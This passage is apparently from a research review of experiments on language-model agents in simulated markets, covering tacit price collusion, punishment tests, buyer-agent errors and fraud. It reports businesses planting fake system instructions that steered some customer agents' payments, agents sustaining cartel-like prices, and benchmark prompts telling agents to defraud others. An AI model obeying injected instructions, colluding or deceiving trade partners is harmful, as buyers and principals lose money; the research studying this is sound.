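The mixed markets had an average profit index of 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual mixed markets differed widely, in both directions. Adding Gemini sellers to a DeepSeek market tripled its profit index, while the market with one seller on each model was close to competitive.

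In the GPT market, the average price of $2.62 was well above the monopoly price, and the sellers lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have under competition. This made the profit index negative. Fierce competition can also produce a negative index, so readers need the price to interpret it.

Opening prices explain much of the pattern. In every run, each Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and each Claude seller at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude sellers nearly stopped changing them. Gemini sellers started and stopped at the highest prices, so they tended to raise a market's final price. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price settled at the opening price of $3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

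Once the market had settled, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, so a rival could have taken its customers with little risk. This fits poorly with the theory of tacit collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high. High prices seem to have lasted partly because the agents stopped looking for more profitable ones.

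Some rivals did benefit. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less than the Gemini sellers and had a higher profit index (0.87 compared with 0.59). A firm whose agent keeps the price high may gain less from it than its competitors do.

Lee's results for particular pairings are tentative, because none of the seven mixed markets differs reliably from its expected value on the paper's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evidence is strongest for the market with one seller on each model, where the effect was almost the same in two batches of runs and passed a second test. The effect of mixing Gemini and GPT changed from negative to positive between the batches, which were run a day apart.

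### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers mostly tested different kinds of variety, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether variety protects buyers. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' goals and the information they could see. Lee kept both the same and varied the model. The experiment in the earlier paper that is closest to Lee's paired a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one, and the price stayed high there too.

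Other evidence also suggests that changing the model alone doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Fish and colleagues report high prices even when the two sellers used different pricing agents. *Institutional AI* tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Lin and colleagues' two-product market. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different companies divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

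The papers do conflict over policy. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage a diversity of pricing algorithms, partly because their language models couldn't coordinate with Q-learning programs. Lee's GPT sellers had a similar effect. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included them, compared with 102 of the 120 runs that didn't. But unstable prices could still be high. In runs with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, prices almost never settled, yet they averaged $2.06, slightly above the monopoly price.

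The designs also make the effect sizes hard to compare. Keppo and colleagues used two sellers in most tests and stopped a run once the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Lee used four sellers and let every run continue, because a pilot had shown that stopping early would miss later price changes, more so for some models than for others. Some of the stable prices in the earlier study might therefore have changed if the runs had continued.

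On this evidence, a regulator should expect differences in agents' goals and information to do more to prevent high prices than a rule that competitors buy their models from different companies. Even differences in goals have a limited effect, since an agent that ignores all future profit is an extreme case. If one firm plans one year ahead and another plans three, they might still behave much like two patient agents.

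### How the firm sets up its agent

Two firms can also use the same model in different ways. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market like the two refurbished-phone dealers', where the goods are identical and the competitive price roughly equals cost.

In one set-up, the agent saw the full history of both sellers' prices and named one price each round. Two such agents kept prices high even though their goods were identical. In another set-up, the agent saw a summary of its own past profits. Every 25 rounds it assigned a probability to each possible price, and ordinary software drew prices at random using those probabilities. Two of these agents moved toward the competitive price.

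The set-ups differ in several ways, so this comparison alone can't show which feature matters. The rival's price history is a plausible candidate, given what Keppo and colleagues found when they hid it from one seller. Some firms may choose the more competitive set-up to save money, because asking a language model for every price is expensive if the goods are cheap.

When Bichler and colleagues mixed set-ups, prices sometimes stayed high without ever settling. One agent would set a high price, and the other would learn to charge a little less. The first would then either cut its price briefly to win customers or jump back to the highest price allowed. A test that looks for two stable, matching prices would miss this pattern, even though buyers pay more than they would under competition.

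The paper also finds that learning software doesn't generally collude, which limits how far the Q-learning result can be generalised. Bichler and colleagues tried seven older learning methods against one another in the market with identical goods. Leaving out one outlying method, 20 of the 21 pairings had reached the competitive price after ten million rounds. So a language model can keep prices high in a market where most older programs don't.

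### What these markets leave out

Calvano, Fish, Keppo and Lee and their colleagues all used the same demand formula, mostly with the same parameter values. This market has appeared in published papers since 2020, so a language model's training data may include it. Keppo and colleagues changed the values in a preliminary check to rule out memorised answers, but used the standard ones in their main experiments. An agent that finds the monopoly price in this market might not find it in an unpublished one.

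The experiments also model buyers with a formula. Some add random variation in demand, but the simulated buyers never bargain, pool their orders or wait for a better offer. In an open agent market, buyers would have their own agents. Double auctions, where both buyers and sellers make offers, are closer to how such a market might work, and Lee mentions a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues of collusion in them.

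The experiments had only two to five sellers, and the results with four and five suggest that high prices would be harder to sustain in larger markets. The main experiments also didn't let new sellers enter, though Garra added one as a possible remedy for high prices. In theory, frequent entry is the strongest force against collusion, so leaving it out probably makes high prices look easier to sustain than they would be if sellers could enter.

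The ban on messages, by contrast, may lead these experiments to understate the risk of collusion, because the agents can coordinate only through prices. Agents in an open market can already write to each other to negotiate and hire, and nothing technical prevents two sellers' agents from discussing prices.

Finally, the owners in these experiments never replace an agent that does badly. In Lee's market with Gemini and DeepSeek, the owner of a Gemini seller would see the DeepSeek sellers earning more and might switch. If both Gemini owners switched, all four sellers would be DeepSeek, and the average profit index in that market was only 0.24. The owners could therefore end the high price that made switching attractive.

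## Tests of whether agents punish a rival that undercuts

If neither seller has ever undercut the other, past prices can't show whether either would punish undercutting. Tran and Yu therefore copy a simulated market while it is running, force one seller in the copy to cut its price, and observe how the other reacts.

### Forcing a price cut

Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. Tran and Yu copy the whole market, including each agent's price history and notes. In the copy only, they replace one seller's next price with $1.63, a 10% cut. Both versions then continue for several rounds, with all the agents again choosing their own prices.

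Language models pick their words partly at random, so Tran and Yu use the same random draws in the two versions to keep them from differing by chance. In a check with no forced cut, the models they ran on their own servers gave identical answers in 94–98% of cases. Models reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23–45%, which makes those results noisier but doesn't bias them.

Tran and Yu record a response of 1 if the rival matches the cut in full, charging $1.63 in the next round of the copy and $1.81 in the original. They record 0 if it charges $1.81 in both.

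They also calculate whether the cut was profitable. At these prices, a seller that drops to $1.63 for one round gains 18% of the profit a seller earns per round under competition. If the rival ignores the cut, the seller keeps that gain. If the rival matches it a round late, after the first seller has returned to $1.81, the first seller loses customers and ends up worse off by 24% of that competitive profit.

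### Ruling out other explanations

Even a seller that maximizes only today's profit partly matches a rival's price cut, so a response counts as punishment only if it is larger than that and makes the cut unprofitable. At a price of $1.81, such a seller lowers its own price by about 0.43 cents for each cent the rival cuts, or about 8 cents for an 18-cent cut.

The tests also include placebos, which are agents with no reason to punish, such as those told that only the current round's profit matters. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had a response of 0.51, which was above the baseline, but a version told to ignore the future had a response of 0.48. The reaction was therefore probably a habit rather than an attempt to keep prices high in later rounds.

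Changing the currency unit can reveal other habits, such as adding a fixed markup. One small model learned to add 50 cents to its cost of $1, close to the competitive markup of 47 cents. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount in the market by ten, the competitive markup rose to $4.73, but the model still added 50 cents.

Tran and Yu checked that the test could detect punishment by running it on agents that should punish. They told Qwen3-8B agents to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one round at the competitive price. These agents cut their prices by 1.72 times the forced cut, which made the forced cut unprofitable. Q-learners, the trial-and-error programs that Calvano and colleagues studied, cut theirs by 1.3 times the forced cut, and the forced cut again lost money.

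### The same profit with and without punishment

Tran and Yu then trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. What the model learned depended on the rival it trained against.

One rival played tit-for-tat, always charging what the model had charged in the previous round. Undercutting this rival won customers for only one round, so the model learned to keep its price high. But this rival never cut its price first, so the model had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut.

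Another rival, a cheater, charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of the rounds. The model learned to copy the cheater's last price, and doing so was immediately profitable.

After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself. The table compares these pairs with other sellers.

| Two identical sellers | Price index | Profit index | Response to a cut | Did cutting pay? |
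|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 13.1 | −1.69 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against its own copies | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | No |
| Trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against the cheater (first run) | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 1.23 | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The pair trained against tit-for-tat and the pair trained against the cheater both charged $2.00 in nearly every round and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an observer could not have told them apart by their prices and profits. In the tit-for-tat pair, each seller acted as though its rival would retaliate, but neither would have. A 10% price cut would have gained a seller 39% of a competitive round's profit over nine rounds. In the cheater-trained pair, the same cut lost 18% because the other seller copied it.

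The size of the response to a price cut also matters, as the pair trained against its own copies shows. Undercutting was unprofitable for that pair only because the price was already close to the competitive level.

The cheater-trained pairs enforced their high price only weakly. Tran and Yu repeated the training nine times with different random draws, and seven of the nine pairs kept a high price. In four of those seven, a seller that cut its price by 10% lost money, though in two cases only narrowly. In the other three, the sellers took turns charging the lower price, so the one that cut first was cheaper every other round and gained from the cut. With only nine runs, the true rate of enforcement could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Small cuts were profitable even in the first run, because the price of $2.00 is above the monopoly price and a seller can therefore gain from a 5% cut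 even when its rival matches it.

### The price war that the models rarely tried

A price war, meaning a cut well below the competitive price, would have stopped the rival from cheating for ten rounds and earned about 5% more than matching the rival's price. The language models didn't learn this without help, apparently because they almost never tried it. In each of the nine runs, the model started a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating.

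Tran and Yu then replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training. The model learned to start price wars in all four of these runs, but in three it did so mainly in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced one. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about 30 times as much experience.

These language models may not stay mild if firms train them for longer or on examples of past price wars. Larger models were no more likely to try a price war before training, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

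### Models that only follow instructions

Most firms would probably give a ready-made model instructions rather than train it to set prices. Of nine such models Tran and Yu tested in the pricing market, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for undercutting. Its instructions, written by Fish and colleagues, were to put long-run profit first. It matched a 10% cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit wasn't reliably above the competitive level.

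One of GPT-5.2's plans was to "match the cut immediately next round". Tran and Yu rebuilt a cartel-like session with the same plans and price history but told the agents that only the current round's profit counted. The agents' response to a price cut fell from a full match to 0.40, about the baseline, although their notes still included the plan to match cuts.

What agents write is otherwise a poor guide to whether they punish. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its answers. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16% of answers but never retaliated. This weakens the evidence from Fish and colleagues, which came from agents' notes and from how closely their prices followed the rival's. Garra summarises that evidence as suggesting that agents partly "fear" retaliation. Tran and Yu found that an agent told to ignore the future followed its rival's past prices about twice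 as closely as GPT-4 had. They didn't test GPT-4 itself, so GPT-4 may still have punished its rival.

Tran and Yu also used a simulated financial market to test whether messages help agents collude. Traders knew an asset's value and could earn more by jointly holding back their orders, since large orders move the price against them. When Qwen3-8B traders could send each other short messages, about 80% of the relevant messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and the other traders didn't respond when Tran and Yu forced one to trade more aggressively. This is mildly reassuring about markets where agents can talk, but the evidence comes from a small model that traded badly even on its own.

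### Do Q-learners enforce high prices?

Tran and Yu treat Q-learners in the pricing market as a known case of punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) question this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, a separate study of 1,024 pairs of learners. They did reproduce the price war and recovery that Calvano and colleagues had seen, and a forced one-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs.

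But the rival usually also cut its price when a seller was forced to raise its own to the monopoly level. Tran and Yu found this in their own Q-learners too. A cartel member would have little reason to retaliate against a rival for charging more, although in theory a strategy could respond to any change.

The recovery of prices is also weak evidence of a strategy. Once learning stops, each program's table is fixed and covers only 225 situations, so the two programs must eventually repeat a cycle of prices. In 89% of pairs, only one such cycle existed, so their prices would return to it after any disturbance.

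Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best strategy against each program's fixed table. On average, it earned 17.5% more than the strategy the other program had settled on. In five pairs that they trained with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%. Q-learners therefore make a one-round undercut unprofitable, but a program that could plan a series of price changes could earn more by abandoning the high price.

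*Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports this with a mathematical model that allows any number of firms. It gives conditions under which Q-learners get stuck at a high price once they stop experimenting, because they never learned what undercutting would earn.

Q-learners' high prices also depended on facing the partner they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had found that prices in such pairs partly recovered if the programs kept learning, but only after tens of thousands of rounds. Separately trained Q-learners that meet in an open market are therefore unlikely to start out with high prices. Language models may be different, because the copies that charged $2.00 in Tran and Yu's experiment had never trained against each other.

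### Why the difference matters for remedies

Buyers pay $2.00 in both the tit-for-tat and the cheater-trained markets, but the remedies differ.

In the tit-for-tat pair, either owner could profit by having its agent try lower prices, and a regulator might need to do little more than tell the owners this. In the cheater-trained pair, an owner that cut its price by 10% would lose money. The regulator would first have to stop the other agent from matching cuts, perhaps by changing its instructions or hiding its rival's prices from it.

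Agents that misread their market may need to learn differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies programs that update their profit estimate only for the price they have just charged. Such a program may have charged the high price only when its rival did too, so its estimate for that price stays high. During a spell of competition, these high estimates lead both sellers back to the high price. If the programs also calculate what the other price would have earned in each round, they don't return to high prices once they have started competing.

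Competition might correct some of these mistakes without a regulator. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) notes that some earlier examples of high prices without threats came from programs that explored too little to price well. An owner who noticed this would want a better program. But owners might not notice if every seller makes the same mistake and earns good profits.

The distinction is less clear for software than for human cartels, because a regulator could in principle edit a punishing agent. Changing one sentence of GPT-5.2's objective stopped the punishment. But firms have ordinary reasons to want agents that plan ahead, so a rule against considering future profit would be costly.

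### Running the test outside the laboratory

All the pricing tests involved two sellers. With more sellers, an agent would have to work out which rival had cut its price, and punishing that rival would hurt the others. The trained language models had at most 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 was the only leading commercial model in the pricing tests, and Tran and Yu chose its two cartel-like sessions for closer study after seeing the results. The relevance of the Q-learning results is uncertain, since *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that firms use this method widely.

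Because the forced cut lasts only one round, the test could miss an agent that tolerates a brief cut but punishes a persistent one. It could also miss profitable plans like those Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated. Combining the two methods is harder for language models, because their behaviour can depend on a long history and can't be read from a table of 225 situations.

A regulator can't copy a live market along with its customers. Tran and Yu suggest either testing a deployed agent in a simulated replica of its market, or forcing price cuts in some real markets and comparing those markets with similar ones. A replica would require the firm's model, instructions and stored notes, and agents can behave differently in situations that the replica leaves out. Comparing real markets requires no replica but gives less precise results, because no two markets are identical before the cut.

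## Simulated markets that coordinate badly

The pricing experiments replaced buyers with a formula and kept every seller in business whatever it earned. Researchers have also built markets where buyers have agents, or where a seller that loses money goes bankrupt. Agents in these markets often do badly even when no one colludes. Buyers miss better offers, willing traders fail to trade, and sellers undercut one another until they run out of cash.

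### A market where both sides have agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which the agents of 100 customers deal with the agents of 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, writes to some of the restaurants it finds, receives priced proposals and pays for one. In a second version, the businesses are home-improvement contractors.

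Each purchase gets a score:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If those items cost $11 on average, their value is $22, and buying them for $10 at a suitable restaurant scores $12. Buying them for $9 at a restaurant without live music scores −$9, which is worse than buying nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores. The highest possible total in the restaurant market was about 2,200.

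Several leading models came close to that maximum when the market gave each agent the three best matches. The agents did less well when they had to search for themselves. Even then, the leading models beat a simple rule of picking the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignoring amenities, so asking the businesses questions had some value.

### More choice, worse purchases

Bansal and colleagues then increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. Most of the rounded figures below come from *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft Research blog post about the same experiments.

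| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100–1,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

GPT-5 has a range because the blog post gives 1,400, while the 44% decline in the paper implies about 1,100. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings.

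Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that the decline occurs because a longer list contains more businesses that don't fit, and the agent writes to some of them. Under this hypothesis, their replies add to the text the model has to keep track of and make it more likely that the first proposal to arrive is a poor one, which the agent then tends to accept.

Sonnet 4 seems to have gone wrong earlier, when choosing which businesses to contact. It sent few messages however long the list was, and often sent them to businesses that didn't offer what the customer wanted. Gemini contacted over a hundred businesses and still lost about a fifth of its welfare, so a wider search didn't solve the problem. An operator could help by returning only a few good matches, but its ranking would then largely determine who makes the sale.

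### The first offer usually wins

In a separate test, each customer's agent could receive three proposals. GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-4B took the first one every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% and the open model GPT-OSS-20B 80%. Each of these five models chose the third proposal either 7% of the time or never. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference for the first proposal that Bansal and colleagues report. In the contractor market, it chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%.

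They summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The direction is clear, but the size is uncertain. The published percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model. For GPT-4.1, the advantage is only 4.5-fold.

The word "quality" also slightly overstates what the test showed. The three businesses appear to have been identical, as they were in a companion test of list position, so the customer would have lost nothing by taking the first offer. But an agent that pays at once can't find out whether a later offer is better. In the phone market, a dealer whose agent offers a price of $195 in one second might beat one whose agent takes ten seconds to offer $175. Dealers would then have more reason to buy faster servers than to cut prices.

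An operator could remove the speed advantage by delivering all the proposals together, but their order on the page might then matter. The leading models of 2025 mostly ignored list position, while Qwen3-4B picked the third-listed business 57% to 67% of the time. Order effects have persisted in later tests. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra an AI shopper will pay because of a marketing cue, found a strong bias toward options listed early. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats a model's preferences as measurable only if the model resists order effects.

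Some businesses in Magentic Marketplace also tried to manipulate customers' agents with fake awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors or fake system instructions. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to businesses that used fake instructions, and the two open models were also swayed by fake awards and reviews.

A real market might correct some of these errors over time. The simulated market had no ratings or refunds, and neither side learned from earlier purchases. One operator also ran both the search and the payments, so it was closer to a platform than an open market.

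### Traders that miss the price

Most large stock exchanges use a double auction, in which a trade happens when a buyer's bid meets a seller's asking price. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that when small groups of people trade this way, prices soon approach the competitive level, even though each person knows only the most they would pay or the least they would accept.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of Smith's experiments with language models. Eleven buyers each had a private maximum price, and eleven sellers each had a private minimum. Both sets of prices ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.50, eight sellers can trade without a loss but only four buyers can, so the sellers left over have a reason to ask for less. At $1.50, eight buyers compete for four sellers. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers can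 trade. If they do, their combined gains are $7.50, the most this market can produce.

Each market lasted five rounds of up to 300 turns, and each agent could trade once per round. On each turn, a randomly chosen agent could make an offer. The offer had to beat the best one from its own side, and it led to a trade if it met the best one from the other side. All 22 agents in a market ran on the same model. The table shows results from the fifth round, averaged over ten runs for each model.

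| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | $0.07 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | $0.23 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | $0.31 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | $0.56 | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices moved steadily closer to $2.00, as people's had, but by the fifth round they were still about as far off as people's had been in the first. Gemini made fewer trades in the last round than in the first. GPT-5.4 captured only 36% of the possible gains in the fourth round.

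This is largely because most agents improved on the best offer by one cent, the smallest amount allowed. Closing a gap of a dollar that way takes about 100 turns, a third of the round. Gemini typically accepted an offer when the gap had narrowed to about 50 cents, but GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap had almost closed, and many rounds ended before that happened.

The design may exaggerate the failure. The instructions mentioned a cap on orders but didn't give the number, so an agent couldn't tell how long it could safely wait. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might produce more trades, but note that a slow market loses gains in the meantime. The human figures come from a single session, although decades of later experiments support the general result. The study wasn't designed to test whether larger models trade worse than smaller ones.

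These results also make collusion harder to identify. Struski and colleagues found that their agents often failed to reach the competitive price even when they weren't colluding. They therefore question why some researchers treat high prices and one-cent undercutting in double auctions as signs of collusion, since this assumes that agents would otherwise reach the competitive price.

### Sellers that undercut into losses

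*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) studied sellers that can go out of business. In a market called The Crash, five firms sell an identical product for a simulated year. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 a unit plus $2 a day in overhead. About 30 customers arrive each day. In the standard version, each customer looks at three firms at random and buys from the cheapest.

If all five firms charge the same price, each sells about six units a day. Three in five customers see any given firm, and a firm that is cheaper than the rest sells to all of them, or 18 units a day. The table shows a firm's daily profit in each case, leaving out taxes and unsold stock.

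| Price | Profit if only this firm charges it | Profit if all five charge it |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $7.00 | $1.00 |
| $1.40 | $5.20 | $0.40 |
| $1.30 | $3.40 | −$0.20 |
| $1.10 | −$0.20 | −$1.40 |
| $1.00 | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| $0.90 | −$3.80 | −$2.60 |

Suppose everyone charges $1.50. If one firm cuts its price to $1.40, it makes $5.20, while the others sell three units each and lose 50 cents. When the others match the cut, each firm makes 40 cents. If one firm then cuts to $1.30, it makes $3.40 until the others follow, and then all five lose money. Undercutting improves a firm's result for the day until the price is close to $1, because the firm owes the overhead anyway, but below $1 every extra sale adds to the loss.

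At $1, a firm loses $2 a day. The market also taxes cash holdings at 5%, and the paper's formula applies this tax every day, so the firm's $500 would last only about 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax.

Karten and colleagues ran this market three times for each of three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, 87% of firms (13 of 15) went bankrupt, and with GPT-5.4, 67% did. Prices in those markets ended at an average of $3.42 and $3.69, respectively, because the surviving firms could charge more once their rivals had gone. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm went bankrupt, and the average price was $1.94.

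Some of these bankruptcies result from ordinary competition. If each firm looks only at today's profit, the competitive price is about $1, and five firms with overhead can't all survive at that price. This doesn't explain prices below $1. The agents may have misjudged their costs, or they may have been trying to outlast their rivals, which would have been profitable given what the survivors charged. The published results don't establish which.

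Letting customers compare more firms made the market less stable. This makes sense, since a customer who sees only one firm can't switch to a cheaper one, while the cheapest of five visible firms gets all 30 customers. Karten and colleagues also tried telling firms to keep their price above cost whatever their rivals did. When customers saw one firm, giving three of the five firms this instruction kept bankruptcies at 20% or less. When customers saw all five, more than 65% of firms failed even if every firm had it, probably because a firm charging a few cents more than the cheapest sold nothing.

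### One seller with many names

The second market in Agent Bazaar has twelve used-car sellers and twelve buyers. One dishonest party controls three, six or nine of the sellers. These Sybil identities all sell poor cars, worth $5,000 each, but describe them as better cars, in different writing styles. A buyer who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000. Buyers rate each purchase. When fewer than 30% of an identity's recent ratings are positive, the dishonest party replaces it with a new identity whose rating starts at 80%.

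With three false identities, the fraudster took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. It then controlled three-quarters of the sellers, so this small share suggests that the buyers avoided most of its cars. They also bought less overall, with bids falling from about ten per round to six, partly because only three honest sellers were left.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the false identities' ratings fell to 40–50%, but the buyers didn't use this difference consistently. The fraudster also benefits from the generous starting score, since a new account looks more reliable than its old one. A registry could start newcomers lower, but that would make it harder for honest sellers to enter.

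Karten and colleagues told some buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality, check the seller's rating and look for patterns across listings. When the fraudster used six false identities, these instructions cut its share of revenue by about 30% and brought buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

### What the training changed

Karten and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, first as a seller and then as a buyer. The model trained against fixed copies of its untrained version, and the market became harder as its results improved.

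As a seller, the trained agent learned to hold a price of about $2.00. A stability score that combines bankruptcies and price swings rose from 0.39 to 0.62–0.64. The trained firms also helped rivals that had no instruction to hold prices up, and those rivals' survival rate rose from 0% to 68%. But the training markets lasted 32 days instead of a year, and the opponents never adapted. A rival that learned to charge $1.95 could take many of the trained firm's customers.

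The gain for buyers was smaller. The trained buyer detected 92% of the false identities, up from 88%, even though it faced about seven of them instead of three. It still bought from false identities 11% of the time, and it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time.

Karten and colleagues combine these results in an "economic alignment" score, which gives equal weight to stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and the agents' profit. The trained model scored 0.79, compared with 0.47 before training, 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT-5.4. The score does not measure the price customers pay, so a stable and profitable cartel would do well on every component except perhaps resistance to fraud.

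### Too high in one market, too low in another

GPT-5.2 agents kept prices high in the two-seller market of the earlier experiments, while GPT-5.4 agents in The Crash undercut each other until most of them failed. Both the models and the markets differ. Garra describes the two-seller design in enough detail to allow a comparison.

| Feature | Two-seller market | The Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 2 | 5 |
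| Products | Similar | Identical |
| A small price cut wins | Some of the rival's customers | Everyone who sees the cheapest firm |
| History each agent sees | Up to 100 rounds, plus its own notes | 3 days |
| Overhead | None | $2 a day |
| Sellers can go bankrupt | No | Yes |

The most important difference is probably how many customers a small price cut wins. Karten and colleagues varied this by changing how many firms each customer saw, and more firms failed when a price cut won more customers. The short history may also matter, because an agent that remembers three days can hardly learn that its price cuts start price wars, but nobody has tested this in The Crash.

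Two agents in the study by Bichler and colleagues kept prices high even though their goods were identical, so identical products can't be the whole explanation. Prices in that study stayed high even when agents had to choose from a list of 21 prices instead of setting any price they liked. The model also matters, since Sonnet 4.6 kept all five firms in business under the same rules. Not every simulation of competing businesses ends in a price war. Karten and colleagues cite Vending-Bench Arena, a contest run by Andon Labs, in which leading models formed what amounted to price cartels.

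The two lines of research also use different standards for prices. Sonnet's $1.94 counts as a success in Agent Bazaar because every firm survived, but it is almost twice the competitive price and would be a warning sign in a study of collusion. The same is true of the trained model's $2.00. Final prices alone could also wrongly suggest collusion in the Gemini and GPT-5.4 markets, where prices above $3 followed a wave of bankruptcies and required no cooperation between sellers.

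Agents may be poor at pricing in unfamiliar markets. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in sealed-bid auctions where buyers' preferences were hidden and rivals adapted. The models that won the most customers often did not earn the most, and the best earned less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight.

### What simulated buyers leave out

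The customers in The Crash always buy from the cheapest firm they see. The published description gives them no maximum price, which may help explain why the surviving firms could charge so much. Real customers could buy something else or stay loyal to a firm that had treated them well, and either would change how much a seller gains by undercutting.

Buyers run by language models behave in more varied ways than buyers that follow a fixed rule, but they aren't reliable substitutes for people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic does. Buyers running on GPT-5.1 focused mostly on price, so in repeated transactions sellers could defraud them and still keep their business. In one-time transactions, the agents were generally much worse at establishing cooperation than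 people in a comparable experiment.

Some buyers in an open agent market would be language models, so their mistakes are worth studying for their own sake. But each would be acting for a person, and these simulations leave that person out. Bansal and colleagues set each meal's value at twice its average price and wrote every requirement into the request. A real customer may forget to mention a requirement, value the meal at far more or less than that, or complain when the wrong dish arrives. After a few bad meals, the customer may also stop using the agent, which no simulated customer could do.

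## Agents that trade second-hand goods for people

Second-hand trade involves much of the detail that simulations of buyers leave out. The seller has one particular phone in a particular condition, and a buyer may turn out to own one already. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market and recorded what every seller really had. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which agents traded the real belongings of the company's staff.

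### A simulated market of 100 agents

Each agent in BazaarBench acts for an invented person who has a few things to sell, with a minimum price, and one thing to buy, with a maximum price. The goods and their prices come from a public sample of eBay listings. Time moves in two-hour steps, and about 70 of the 100 agents act in each. Agents can search, send messages, bargain, arrange a meeting or a shipment, inspect an item, confirm a sale and rate each other.

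Wang and colleagues first ran three base markets for 30 simulated days. All the agents in a market used the same model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. They then copied each market at day 30 and ran the copies for seven more days. In each copy, a tested model took over the same 20 agents, with their goods and histories, while the other 80 kept the base model. The tested models were the three above plus GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B. Three base markets, five tested models and three sets of instructions gave 45 continuations.

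The ordinary instructions told agents to get good deals for their principals, but to list only goods they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private. The deadline instructions added three sales to make within five days, two purchases to make within three days and a $400 debt to pay, along with a statement that this pressure was no reason to break rules. The adversarial instructions told the 20 agents to take money from the others, for example by listing goods they didn't own. Wang and colleagues added this text to the ordinary instructions without removing anything, so these agents were told both to cheat and to be honest.

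### Six failures and five stages

The benchmark covers six types of failure. Each can happen in the sale of a single phone.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Overstated condition | The seller's agent lists a "good" phone as "like new" |
| Item not owned | It lists a phone that the seller doesn't have |
| Double promise | It promises the same phone to one buyer for $200 and to another for $210 |
| Early confirmation | It asks the buyer to confirm the sale before the phone is due to arrive |
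| Privacy or payment breach | It asks for the buyer's home address, or for payment outside the platform |
| False reputation claim | It claims 200 five-star reviews when the seller's profile shows none |

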